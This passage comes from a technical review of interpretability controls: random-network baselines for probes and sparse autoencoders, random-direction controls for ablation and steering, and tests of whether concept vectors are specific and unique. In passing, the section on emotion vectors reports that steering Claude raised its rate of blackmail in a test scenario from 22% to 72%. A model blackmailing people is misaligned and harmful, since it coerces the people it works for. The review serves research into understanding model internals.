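| Trained network, shuffled labels | Could the method get this result by fitting noise? |
| Partly trained network | Does the result need the later stages of training? |

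If a direction outperforms those found in fully random networks, training contributed to the result. The direction may still represent the wrong concept, such as formality instead of politeness. The comparison also does not show that the model uses the information, or that no other direction would explain the data equally well. *Dead Salmons* calls the test a low bar and treats the lack of a unique explanation as the deeper problem.

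A layer can also contain information about a concept without beating the null. BERT's other layers contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the token embeddings and remains after a pass through random layers, so the comparison shows no significant gain from training.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels, so there are no labels to shuffle, and the natural check is to train one on a random network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They scored the resulting directions with an automatic test of interpretability, in which a language model reads passages that activate a direction, describes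 what they have in common, and uses the description to predict which words activate the direction.

In the larger models, directions from random transformers scored about as well as directions from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. This suggests that an SAE needs little more than a consistent vector for each word to produce directions that are easy to describe.

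In random transformers, though, the directions tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained ones the later layers had directions that responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each direction's activity across tokens, which is low when one token accounts for most of that activity. A description such as "the word 'river'" can be accurate and score well without showing anything about what the network learned.

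Other results show a clearer difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger difference in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language is a special case, because individual words are both rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. They also acknowledge that an SAE may be describing a random transformer correctly, since the network still passes on the sparse structure of its input.

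### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the directions that produced them.

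Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so there Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions keep their random initial values, and only the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine which inputs activate each direction, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
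- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table gives results for one SAE design with 73,728 directions at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The frozen decoder in the table used covariance-matched random directions. The probing columns give the accuracy of predicting concepts such as sentiment or profession from the best one or five directions, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing test copies selected coefficients from, for example, "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there.

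| Version | Explained variance | Probing, best direction | Probing, best five | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its directions scoring above 0.7.

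Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, although no single baseline does so on every metric. Their summary compares the trained SAE with the frozen-decoder baseline on probing but with the soft-frozen one on editing. Each metric has 30 comparisons, covering two SAE designs, three layers from two language models and five variants of the baselines. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for single-direction probing and 20 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equal.

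The soft-frozen decoder accounts for six of the ten editing comparisons in which trained decoders did not score higher, but it is less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations above chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of containing a given true direction exactly, but it could still contain a substantial partial match. Their tests with tighter limits suggest that the learned part matters. Raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, and freezing the directions completely, with the same uniform random start, lowered it to 0.562.

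The other four non-significant editing results come from layer 19 of Gemma, where the test could hardly show a difference between the trained SAEs and the baselines. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it preserves the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At that layer, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines scored 0.49–0.51.

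One objection to the comparison is that SAE directions may be meaningful in groups rather than one by one. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers label and steer with individual directions, which therefore need to be meaningful on their own. They also point out that when probes used the best five directions, the best baseline was only 3.0–7.9% below the trained SAE. But in five of the six settings this gap was larger than with single directions, which gives the objection some support.

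The metrics may also be too blunt to reveal what training adds. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two SAEBench metrics, neither of them in the table above, failed several of his checks. The others were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. This fits the view of Korznikov and colleagues, who present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training the frozen baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each metric separately.

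## Does the model respond differently to concept directions than to random ones?

To test whether a model uses a concept direction, researchers change the activations along it, make equally large changes along random directions, and compare the effects in later layers or in the output. This comparison is needed because neither a surprising cosine nor a probe that beats random networks shows that the model uses the direction. The result depends on what researchers measure, because the arithmetic makes some effects larger for a concept direction whether or not the model uses it.

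### Ablation in 29 models

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, compared concept directions with random ones for 17 concepts, including negation, sarcasm and urgency. The 29 models had 70 million to 14 billion parameters and no chat training. Each concept had about 250 pairs of passages on the same topic, one expressing the concept and one not. Henry computed a difference of means from the activations at the last token, ablated that direction, and measured how far apart the two groups were at the model's final layer:

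S = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ / √(½(tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀))

This is the distance between the group means, relative to the spread within the groups.

Across 472 concept–model pairs, ablating the concept direction reduced S by 66.3% on average, while ablating a uniformly random direction reduced it by 0.07%. In every pair, the concept direction had a larger effect than any of the ten random directions.

The random figure follows from the average squared cosine derived earlier, because a random ablation removes about 1/m of the squared distance between the means, or 0.02% to 0.20% in these models. Doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio between the two reductions (a median of 2,552), so we can learn little about concepts from the ratio. Henry reports it but does not treat it as an effect size.

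The 66.3% is harder to interpret, because the measure favours the direction under test. The direction v is μ₁ − μ₀ scaled to length 1, so ablating it in the layer it comes from leaves

(μ₁ − μ₀) − ((μ₁ − μ₀)·v)v = 0

The same holds for any two groups of texts, including two made by splitting one group at random. The reduction in S can still be incomplete, because Henry often took v from the layer before the ablation and always measured S at the final layer. But many of the ablations were at or near the final layer, so few or no later layers could restore the difference. A shuffled-label control, with each shuffled direction scored on its own shuffled groups, would show how much of the 66.3% is automatic, which uniform random directions can't.

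A more demanding test checks whether a probe can still detect the concept in new texts after the ablation. Henry reports that the probe's score fell from 0.995 to 0.64 in GPT-2, where guessing gives 0.5, but stayed about the same in Gemma-2-2b (0.948 before, 0.95 after). In the two Gemma-2 models, ablating the concept direction still reduced S by 38.6% on average, and it reduced S more than ablating any of the ten random directions in every pair. A direction can therefore pass this random control even if a probe detects the concept equally well after the direction is removed. Henry's explanation is that 250 pairs are too few for Gemma-2. Directions computed from two halves of the texts had an average cosine of 0.76 in Gemma-2-2b, compared with 0.97 in seven other models. Henry has not yet tested whether the ablations change what the models write.

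#### What ten random draws can show

Ten random draws are too few to tell us much about any single pair, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. Even if a fifth of all random directions worked as well as the concept direction, ten draws would include none of them about one time in nine. The evidence comes instead from the consistency of the results across pairs, and from calculating what a uniform random direction should do.

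The perfect record is also partly due to the choice of pairs. Henry started with 493 pairs and excluded 21 in which ablating the concept direction did not reduce the separation. Most of the excluded pairs came from GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium, where ablation often increased the separation. Ablating random directions produced reductions so close to zero that almost any clear reduction from ablating the concept direction would be larger.

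The same study also shows how a badly matched control can mislead. Concept directions rotate from layer to layer, and Henry proposed ablating them just after a stretch of rotation ends. This outperformed ablation at a control layer in 94.5% of pairs, but it ablated 2.57 layers on average, while the control ablated only one, usually at a shallower depth. When Henry matched the number and depth of the layers, the method did better in 53.3% of pairs, which is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.46).

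### Steering in 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured the effect on the model's output. They tested 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, using 24 concepts arranged in pairs such as Paris and Tokyo or freedom and justice. The direction for Paris was a difference of means between sentences about Paris and neutral ones. They steered along it on neutral prompts and recorded the change in

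log p(Paris words) − log p(Tokyo words)

where the Paris words include "France" and "Eiffel". They applied four controls:

- The strength is a fraction c of the activation's length, so that h′ = h + c‖h‖v.
- The Paris direction must raise the difference, and the Tokyo direction must lower it.
- Random directions, of which they drew five, must not have the same effect.
- They choose the layer and strength on some of the concepts and score the others.

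A concept passes if its own direction, the competing direction and the random directions all behave as required. The pass rate ranged from 0.71 to 1.00 in the 12 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and from 0.38 to 0.92 in the five larger models. The two ranges aren't comparable because Wu and colleagues searched fewer layers and strengths in the larger models. The average effect on the log-probabilities was clearly positive at every model size.

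This is better evidence than the fall in class separation, because arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee it. The change has to pass through the remaining layers and alter the output in a particular way. But some of the sentences used to compute each direction name the concept, and the score counts that name and closely related words, so a direction that only made "Paris" and "Eiffel" more likely would pass. Wu and colleagues suggest repeating the test without the names.

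#### The false scaling trend

The controls on strength, layer and measurement matter most when we compare models. Wu and colleagues first used a common procedure without these controls. They added the raw difference of means, multiplied by the same number in every model, at one fixed relative depth, and measured the probability of the first target token. Across five Qwen3 models, the effect grew steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so larger models appeared easier to steer. Ali and colleagues (2025) had found the opposite trend in Llama 2 models.

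The models were not perturbed equally, because the raw vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size. With all the controls in place, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). This interval includes both zero and a substantial rise, so Wu and colleagues conclude only that they detected no trend.

They also say that correcting any one of the three choices (units, measure, or layer and strength) removes the trend. Their experiment supports this only for the measure. They compared raw with scaled units, and a fixed layer and strength with chosen ones, but used the Paris-minus-Tokyo type of measure in all four combinations. None showed a significant trend. Even raw units at a fixed layer and strength gave a slope of +0.22 (interval −0.02 to +0.62). So although raw units made the comparison unfair,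 they did not produce the false trend on their own.

Testing at one fixed layer and strength can also miss a real effect, so a failure to steer there is weak evidence that a direction does nothing. At two thirds of the model's depth, with a push as long as the activation, the pass rates for the five Qwen3 models were 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. When Wu and colleagues chose the layer using a separate set of concepts, the best one was always at about 0.8 of the model's depth. The effect grew with strength up to a point, then shrank as the output degraded.

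### Small pushes and error correction

Large pushes like these can disrupt a model in many ways. In any direction, the model's response stays nearly flat until the push reaches a certain size. Researchers call this flat region an activation plateau. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether the plateau has a different shape around concept directions.

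Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect this because superposition causes interference. A model that computes with overlapping features has to suppress the many small, unintended readouts while letting the large, real ones through, which they call feature-specific error correction. If a model does this, a push along one feature direction should have more effect than an equally large push spread over two.

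They tested the prediction mainly in Gemma-2-9B, with two directions at a time:

1. Take the activation at the last token of a short text, at layer 2, and rotate it towards one direction while keeping its length fixed.
2. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the activation near the end of the model has moved.
3. Record the size of push at which this movement crosses a threshold, using the median over 30 texts.
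4. Repeat with the other direction and with mixtures of the two.

They then fitted an exponent p to the results:

(x/x₀)^p + (y/y₀)^p = 1

Here x and y are the parts of a mixed push along the two directions at the point where the plateau ends, and x₀ and y₀ are the pushes needed along each direction alone. If p = 2, a mixture works as well as a pure push, once we allow for one direction being more sensitive than the other. If p is greater than 2, the mixture has to be larger. For two equally sensitive directions, an equal mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure push, which gives the last column of this table:

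| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Most active SAE directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| Directions optimised for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Difference of means for random pairs of texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Main axes of variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | Under 1% |
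| Uniform random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | Under 1% |

The most useful control is the difference of means for random pairs. It is computed the same way as the concept directions and has the uneven spread of real activations, but the pairs share no concept. Its exponent is close to 2, so uneven spread alone doesn't explain the higher exponent for concept directions.

The mean exponent for concept directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and many choices of layer, threshold, text and measure. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated concept directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. The SAE result comes from only the 33 most active directions of one SAE in one model.

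A small artificial network with known features gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. When the test directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the true features, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore think that the concept directions in language models are imperfect estimates of real features and the exponent for the real features is higher. They put little weight on the exact numbers because the artificial network has only two layers and differs from a language model in other ways.

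An exponent of p = 2 would rule out computation in superposition, which requires a model to single out more directions than it has dimensions. The response would then depend on a quadratic form vᵀAv, which has at most m independent axes in m dimensions, so it couldn't single out more than m directions.

An exponent above 2 is compatible with error correction but doesn't establish it. The plateau may come from a general robustness that models acquire in training. Later layers may also pull unusual activations back towards ordinary ones, whatever the directions of the features. This could also favour pure directions, because a push towards French produces activations like those of French text, while a push halfway between French and Haskell may produce activations unlike those of any ordinary text. A high exponent also doesn't show that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments,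 Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Mathematical concepts

In the experiments so far, concept directions clearly differed from random ones on average. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) found a much weaker difference for mathematical concepts such as groups, rings and trees. Gangloff tested two reasoning models based on Qwen, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 12 pairs of concepts in which one is more general than the other, as a ring is more general than a field. While the model wrote about the special case, Gangloff steered it along the direction of the general concept.

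Another language model compared each steered text with an unsteered one from the same prompt and judged which was more about the general concept. The score is the share of comparisons the steered text won minus the share the unsteered text won. When Gangloff subtracted the concept vector in the smaller model, the score was −0.18 (±0.04), but random directions gave −0.11. More than half of the apparent effect therefore came from disturbing the activations in any direction. Adding the vector had no detectable effect, with scores between −0.12 and +0.07 and margins of error of about 0.15.

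The judge may have been too insensitive to detect a change in these texts. To test this, Gangloff inserted sentences about the general concept into unsteered texts. In texts about the special case, the judge detected the sentences only if they named the concept, so its failure to detect an effect there is weak evidence that there was none. The concept's name did appear more often when Gangloff added the vector (0.73 times per 100 words, up from 0.51) and less often when Gangloff subtracted it (0.33).

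The judge did better on answers to unrelated questions, such as how many seconds there are in a week. One inserted sentence that didn't name the concept scored +0.33. It also raised the concept's readout by 0.15 standard deviations when Gangloff ran the finished text through the model again without steering. Steering raised the readout more, by 0.21 standard deviations, as if the text were more about the concept, but it scored at most +0.01 with the judge.

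Even the readout was not very specific. One set of concept vectors, made by subtracting the average activation on general mathematical text, changed the readouts of mathematical concepts by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on average, about as much as random directions did. These vectors had a large shared component, with mean cosines of 0.68 to 0.79 between them. Subtracting the average over all the concepts removed that component and helped. The new vectors raised their own concept's readout for 48 of 53 concepts in the larger model and 36 of 53 in the smaller one, compared with about 26 expected by chance. But when Gangloff ranked 136 concepts by how much their readouts rose, the steered concept's median rank was only between 17th and 48th.

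### Why emotion vectors have stronger effects

Emotion vectors seem to do much more. Besides the changes in Claude's preferences described earlier, Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering with an emotion vector raised the rate of blackmail in one test scenario from 22% to 72%. According to Gangloff, the steering strength was only about 0.05 of a typical activation's length. The mathematical vectors did not change the readout at that strength. They began to work at about 0.15 in the larger model and 0.36 in the smaller one, and above 0.55 the text soon became incoherent. The comparison is only a rough one, because the models, layers and measures all differ. A rise in blackmail is also a different kind of result from a judgement that a text is more about an emotion.

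Gangloff therefore compared 48 emotions with 136 mathematical concepts in the same two models. Gangloff added a vector while the model read a fixed text, then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how much its log-probability rose. Rank 1 for the concept's name (or the first token of a longer name) means the vector raised that token's log-probability more than any other token's.

| Vector added | Median rank of the name, 7B model | Median rank of the name, 32B model |
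|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 46–60 | 20–40 |
| Mathematical concept with an everyday name, such as "ring" | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
| Other mathematical concept | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

Random directions gave median ranks between 3,500 and 106,000. The ranks for technical concept vectors overlap with this range, while those for emotion vectors are far outside it.

The difference follows from how well each concept vector aligns with what Gangloff calls the writing vector, the direction that most increases the probability of the concept's name. If the cosine between the two is 0.01, steering with the concept vector has to be 100 times as strong as steering with the writing vector to have the same effect on the name's probability. The average cosine for emotions was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.09 in the larger one. For mathematical concepts, the medians were 0.02 and 0.01, about what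 we would expect between unrelated directions. The subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference, because the ten mathematical concepts with the largest cosines had median ranks of 13 and 131.

The gap remained when Gangloff kept only single-token names, so it can't be fully explained by emotion words more often being a single token. Concept names in the source texts don't explain it either. They appeared in 38% of the mathematical texts and none of the emotion texts, which should have helped the mathematical vectors.

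Gangloff's own hypothesis is that how easily a concept can be steered depends on which words are likely to come next. An emotion affects the tone of a whole text, so activations at the end of an angry text already make angry words more likely. A mathematical text is more likely to continue with a connecting word such as "therefore", whatever concept it discusses. If this is right, concepts with a characteristic vocabulary, such as proof by induction with its "base case", should be easier to steer. The audit by Wu and colleagues gives some support for this. In Qwen3-8B, the average effect was 20.4 for objects, 17.4 for people and 14.6 for cities, but only 7.5 for abstract concepts such as freedom or justice, which probably have fewer distinctive words.

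How a vector is computed may matter as much as the kind of concept it represents. Gangloff computed the standard vectors at the last token of a text, which may carry little information about the subject of a mathematical passage. Gangloff also computed differences of means at the name of an object in questions such as whether the integers are a group. These vectors separated objects that have a given structure from those that don't with scores of 0.82 to 0.89, while the standard vectors scored 0.44 to 0.52 on the same questions, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models therefore represent facts about these concepts that the standard vectors miss. Gangloff has not yet used the judge to assess texts steered with emotion vectors, but lists this as a possible extension of the study.

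## Does each concept have a direction of its own?

A vector that clearly differs from random ones may still not be specific to one concept. It may be nearly the same as the vector for a neighbouring concept, or change the output mainly through something the two concepts share. Many vectors may also work equally well, or the concept may need several directions at once. Random controls don't detect these problems, because a random direction has almost nothing in common with either concept.

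### Telling neighbouring concepts apart

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 1,036 concepts and compared them with each other. Each vector contrasts a concept with a named opposite, such as warmth with coldness. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each contrast, about two million in all, in five languages and ten genres. Matched stories share a setup and characters, so the difference between the two sides' means should contain little besides the concept.

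Some of the resulting vectors are very close together. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy, 0.887 with emotional availability and 0.850 with care. The warmth vector's median cosine with the other 1,035 vectors is 0.163. The cosines in between fall gradually, with no gap to mark where a group of related concepts ends.

With a cosine of 0.943, warmth and empathy could be two noisy estimates of the same direction. Scherbakov and colleagues checked this with a split-half test:

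1. Split each concept's stories into two halves, with 500 stories per side, and compute a vector from each half.
2. Take the cosine between the two vectors for the same concept, and correct it for the larger number of stories behind the full vector. This measures the noise.
3. Take the cosine between a vector from one half and the nearest other concept's vector from the other half, so that sampling errors common to both can't make them look more alike.
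4. Convert both cosines to sines, which are larger for larger angles, and divide the distance to the neighbour by the noise.

The ratio was above 2.4 for every concept in all three models tested. For a typical concept, the cosine between the two halves was 0.994 to 0.995, so the sine was about 0.1. For warmth and empathy, the sine is √(1 − 0.943²) = 0.33, more than three times as large even before the correction in step 2.

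So neighbouring vectors are reproducibly different, but this test measures only the noise from the choice of stories. It misses anything that affects both halves in the same way, such as the model that wrote the stories or their vocabulary. Vectors from one writer's stories had a median cosine of only about 0.87 with vectors from the other writer's. That is a sine of 0.49, a larger distance than the one between warmth and empathy. To test vocabulary in ten concepts, the researchers replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns. Eight of the new vectors had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, so most of the vector doesn't depend on those words, but a cosine of 0.94 is again about the distance between warmth and empathy.

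These shifts may move all the vectors together, which could leave neighbouring concepts distinguishable. Changing the prompt format does roughly this, since ten axes account for 71–75% of the displacement across all 1,036 concepts. But the factor of 2.4 does not prevent confusion between warmth and empathy if someone takes the two vectors from different sources.

The vectors also have a lot in common. In Qwen3-8B, six axes account for 64% of their total squared length, and 46 axes account for 90%. The leading axis accounts for 24% and runs roughly from good to bad, with earning trust and collaboration at one end and sabotage and exploitation at the other. The same six axes appear in the other two models. A typical concept vector has about two thirds of its squared length along these six axes, which it shares with many other concepts.

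Scherbakov and colleagues therefore warn that a high readout may come from a nearby or correlated concept. Their steering test has the same problem, because it didn't measure whether steering also raised other concepts. A judge scored whether each steered answer expressed the target concept, addressed the prompt and read fluently, and scores averaged between 1.18 and 1.27 out of 2 at the best settings. An empathy vector that raised warmth as much as empathy would score just as well.

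### The competing-target test

We can test whether a vector acts through its own concept by using the vector for a competing concept as a control. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) does this for two ethical theories. Kantian deontologists judge an act by whether it follows the right kind of rule, and act utilitarians judge it by how much welfare it brings about. Both may advise against deceiving a friend, the Kantian because deception treats a person merely as a means and the utilitarian because the lie would reduce overall welfare. A Kantian vector should produce the Kantian reason, not just more moral reasoning of any kind.

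The test has six steps:

1. Run the model on moral dilemmas, once with a neutral instruction to give a decision and reasons, and once with an instruction that defines one framework and asks the model to apply it. The average difference in activations gives the vector for that framework. Build the other framework's vector in the same way.
2. Give the model new dilemmas with the neutral instruction, and steer along each vector in turn.
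3. Have another language model score every answer for both frameworks. It gives up to two points each for the standard used, its application to the case and its support for the conclusion, and divides the total by six.
4. Calculate how much higher each framework scores under its own vector than under its competitor's, and average the two differences.
5. Test whether this average is smaller than 1/12, which is half a point on the six-point scale.
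6. Repeat the comparison with instructions in place of vectors, to check that the scores can separate the frameworks at all.

Xu and Sun call the result of step 4 the specificity. If K and U are the Kantian and utilitarian scores, and v_K and v_U the two vectors, it is

specificity = ½ [K(v_K) − K(v_U) + U(v_U) − U(v_K)]

Averaging over both frameworks matters because one vector may be stronger than the other. If both vectors encourage all moral reasoning but the Kantian one does so more, the Kantian difference is too high and the utilitarian difference is too low, and averaging them cancels most of the error.

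Step 5 is an equivalence test. The vectors count as interchangeable only if the upper end of the confidence range is below 1/12, so a small or noisy sample makes that conclusion harder to reach. An ordinary significance test, by contrast, may find no difference just because the sample is small.

Instructions largely separated the frameworks, with specificity between 0.74 and 0.98 (the maximum is 1) across Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. But the vectors moved both scores by about the same amount. Xu and Sun computed the vectors in three ways and tested each at two strengths in each model. Specificity fell below the margin in all 18 combinations, with upper bounds of at most 0.05. They then tested the difference-of-means vectors on 24 more dilemmas at the higher strength. Over all 32, specificity was between 0.001 and 0.021.

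Part of the evidence doesn't depend on the judge. The models always chose the most likely next token, so any difference between two answers had to come from the vectors. At the lower strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced the same answer, word for word, in 19% to 59% of cases. In Qwen, most of these answers were also identical to the unsteered one, so neither vector had changed the text. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of them differed from the unsteered answer, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way.

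This steering was weak. Even the higher strength was only a sixth to a half of the length of the original difference in activations, so Xu and Sun also steered at that full length and at twice that length. The difference of means reached the margin only in OLMo at double length, with a specificity of 0.14. Both vectors lowered the utilitarian score in that test, but the Kantian one lowered it more. Several of the other results at these strengths were inconclusive, so the evidence that the vectors are interchangeable is strongest for weak steering. The Kantian scores are also noisy. A second judge's Kantian scores correlated with the first judge's at only 0.22 to 0.34, although that judge put every result it checked in the main experiment in the same category as the first judge did.

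### Shared and specific components

The geometry of the two vectors explains much of this. We can write any pair of vectors as

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s = (v_K + v_U)/2 is the shared component and d = (v_K − v_U)/2 is the specific component. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is c, then s and d are perpendicular, and

‖s‖² = (1 + c)/2 and ‖d‖² = (1 − c)/2

The measured cosines between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors were 0.85 to 0.90. At 0.875, about 6% of each vector's squared length lies along the direction that distinguishes the two, and the rest lies along the direction they share. Pushing an activation 4 units along the Kantian vector moves it 3.87 units along the shared direction and 1 unit along the distinguishing one. The same push along the utilitarian vector also moves it 3.87 units along the shared direction, but 1 unit the opposite way along the distinguishing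 one.

The shared component seems to represent a request to apply some framework. It resembled the effect of an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework more than that of a filler paragraph as long as the definitions. Vectors for three other ethical theories also had a large part in common with it. The shared component of an economic and a legal perspective had a cosine of about 0.7 with it, so it isn't specific to ethics. Taking a difference of means makes this overlap likely, because a Kantian instruction differs from a neutral one both in requiring a framework and in which framework it requires, and the difference includes both.

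Vectors from the same recipe can pass the test if they have less in common. Xu and Sun showed this with instructions to write in an optimistic or a pessimistic tone. In the table, "natural length" means the full length of the original difference in activations.

| | Kantian and utilitarian | Optimistic and pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.85–0.90 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Specific share of squared length | 5–8% | 25–40% |
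| Specificity at natural length | 0.02–0.03 | 0.05–0.17 |
| Specificity at twice that length | 0.05–0.14 | 0.22–0.28 |
| Specificity of instructions | 0.80–0.98 | 0.69–0.95 |

At twice their natural length, the tone vectors reached the margin in all three models, and a second judge agreed. Each vector moved the text towards its own tone.

The size of the specific component is only part of the explanation, because that component also has little effect on its own. Steering along the axis that separates the frameworks, again at its natural length, had about a tenth of the effect of an instruction. A random direction as long as the framework vectors had about as much effect. At four times its natural length, the separating axis had 19% to 43% of the instruction's effect, compared with at most 13% for a random direction of similar length.

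Xu and Sun also replaced the last prompt token's activations, at every layer, with those from a prompt that defined the framework. This recovered at most 2% of the instruction's effect. The model apparently keeps using the instruction's tokens as it writes, so no single position contains a summary that a vector could reproduce.

#### The specificity ratio

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, measured the specific share for more than two vectors at once. If u is a unit vector along the average of the vectors in the comparison, the specificity ratio of a vector v is

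‖v − (v·u)u‖² / ‖v‖²

For two vectors of equal length, this is (1 − c)/2 again.

Liu gave medical exam questions to Llama-3.1-8B and computed a difference of means between its correct answers and each of three kinds of wrong answer. The model either stated false facts, reasoned badly from correct facts, or did what Liu calls overthinking, where it reasons at length to a wrong answer on a question it usually gets right. The ratio for overthinking was 0.119, so 88% of the vector's squared length lay along an axis common to all three kinds of error. The direction for refusing harmful requests had a ratio of 0.999.

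Steering modestly increased refusals, from 4 to 9 out of 50 borderline requests at the best setting. None of 29 ways of steering reliably improved the medical answers, and steering towards correct answers along the shared axis lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Liu suggests that researchers could treat a low ratio as a sign that steering is likely to fail, but acknowledges that this rests on only two cases.

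The two ratios are not really comparable, because Liu used the overthinking vector, but not the refusal vector, to define the shared axis. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions would have an average ratio of 1 − 1/4,096, or about 0.9998. Refusal's ratio of 0.999 therefore shows that refusal has little to do with medical errors, as we would have expected. When Liu included refusal in the average, refusal's ratio fell to 0.851 and overthinking's rose to 0.335.

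The value for overthinking also adds little information beyond the cosines between the error vectors. Three vectors of equal length that all have cosine c with each other have a ratio of 2(1 − c)/3, which is 0.12 for the average cosine here of 0.82. To learn whether refusal has a direction of its own, we would have to compare it with more similar behaviors, such as giving a warning or expressing doubt. The tasks also differ, since a model settles whether to refuse in its first few words, whereas a correct diagnosis depends on a long chain of reasoning.

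### Is the direction unique?

Even a vector that acts through its own concept may not be the only one that does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one vector. Their argument uses the matrix J, which contains the rate at which each of the model's output scores changes as we change each entry of the activation. For a small steering strength α,

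output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + αJv

Suppose some nonzero vector n has no effect on the output, so Jn = 0. Then J(v + n) = Jv, and steering with v + n gives the same output as steering with v. The same is true if we add any multiple of n to v, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v. The set of all vectors with no effect is the null space of J.

The algebra is correct, but it is less clear that a suitable n exists. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each dimension of the activation. It usually has many more rows than columns, so it need not have a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that the effective rank of such matrices is often low, but a low effective rank implies directions with very little effect rather than none. J also differs from prompt to prompt, and n must have no effect on any of them. So in practice the argument is about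 vectors that are nearly equivalent under small pushes.

Their experiments covered five traits, including formality and politeness, in two models. They added a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector and compared texts steered with the original and new vectors. On average, the trait scores differed by 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other. They count anything below 0.2 as negligible. This is not very surprising, since the new vector still contains all of the old one, and random directions usually do little by themselves. In a larger test with 50 perpendicular vectors for each trait, the average difference exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model.

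A better test compared the difference of means with the main axis of variation in the same activations. The two vectors had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, but the scores of the steered texts never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. This difference is between two steered texts, though, so it would be just as small if neither vector had much effect. Sentiment in Llama illustrates the problem, because the two vectors gave similar scores despite a cosine of −0.54. If one of them clearly made the text more positive, we would expect the other to make it more negative, unless the rest of that vector happened to compensate.

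Suppose that the argument holds anyway. We could then no longer conclude from behaviour that a vector is the only direction for politeness, but several things would remain intact:

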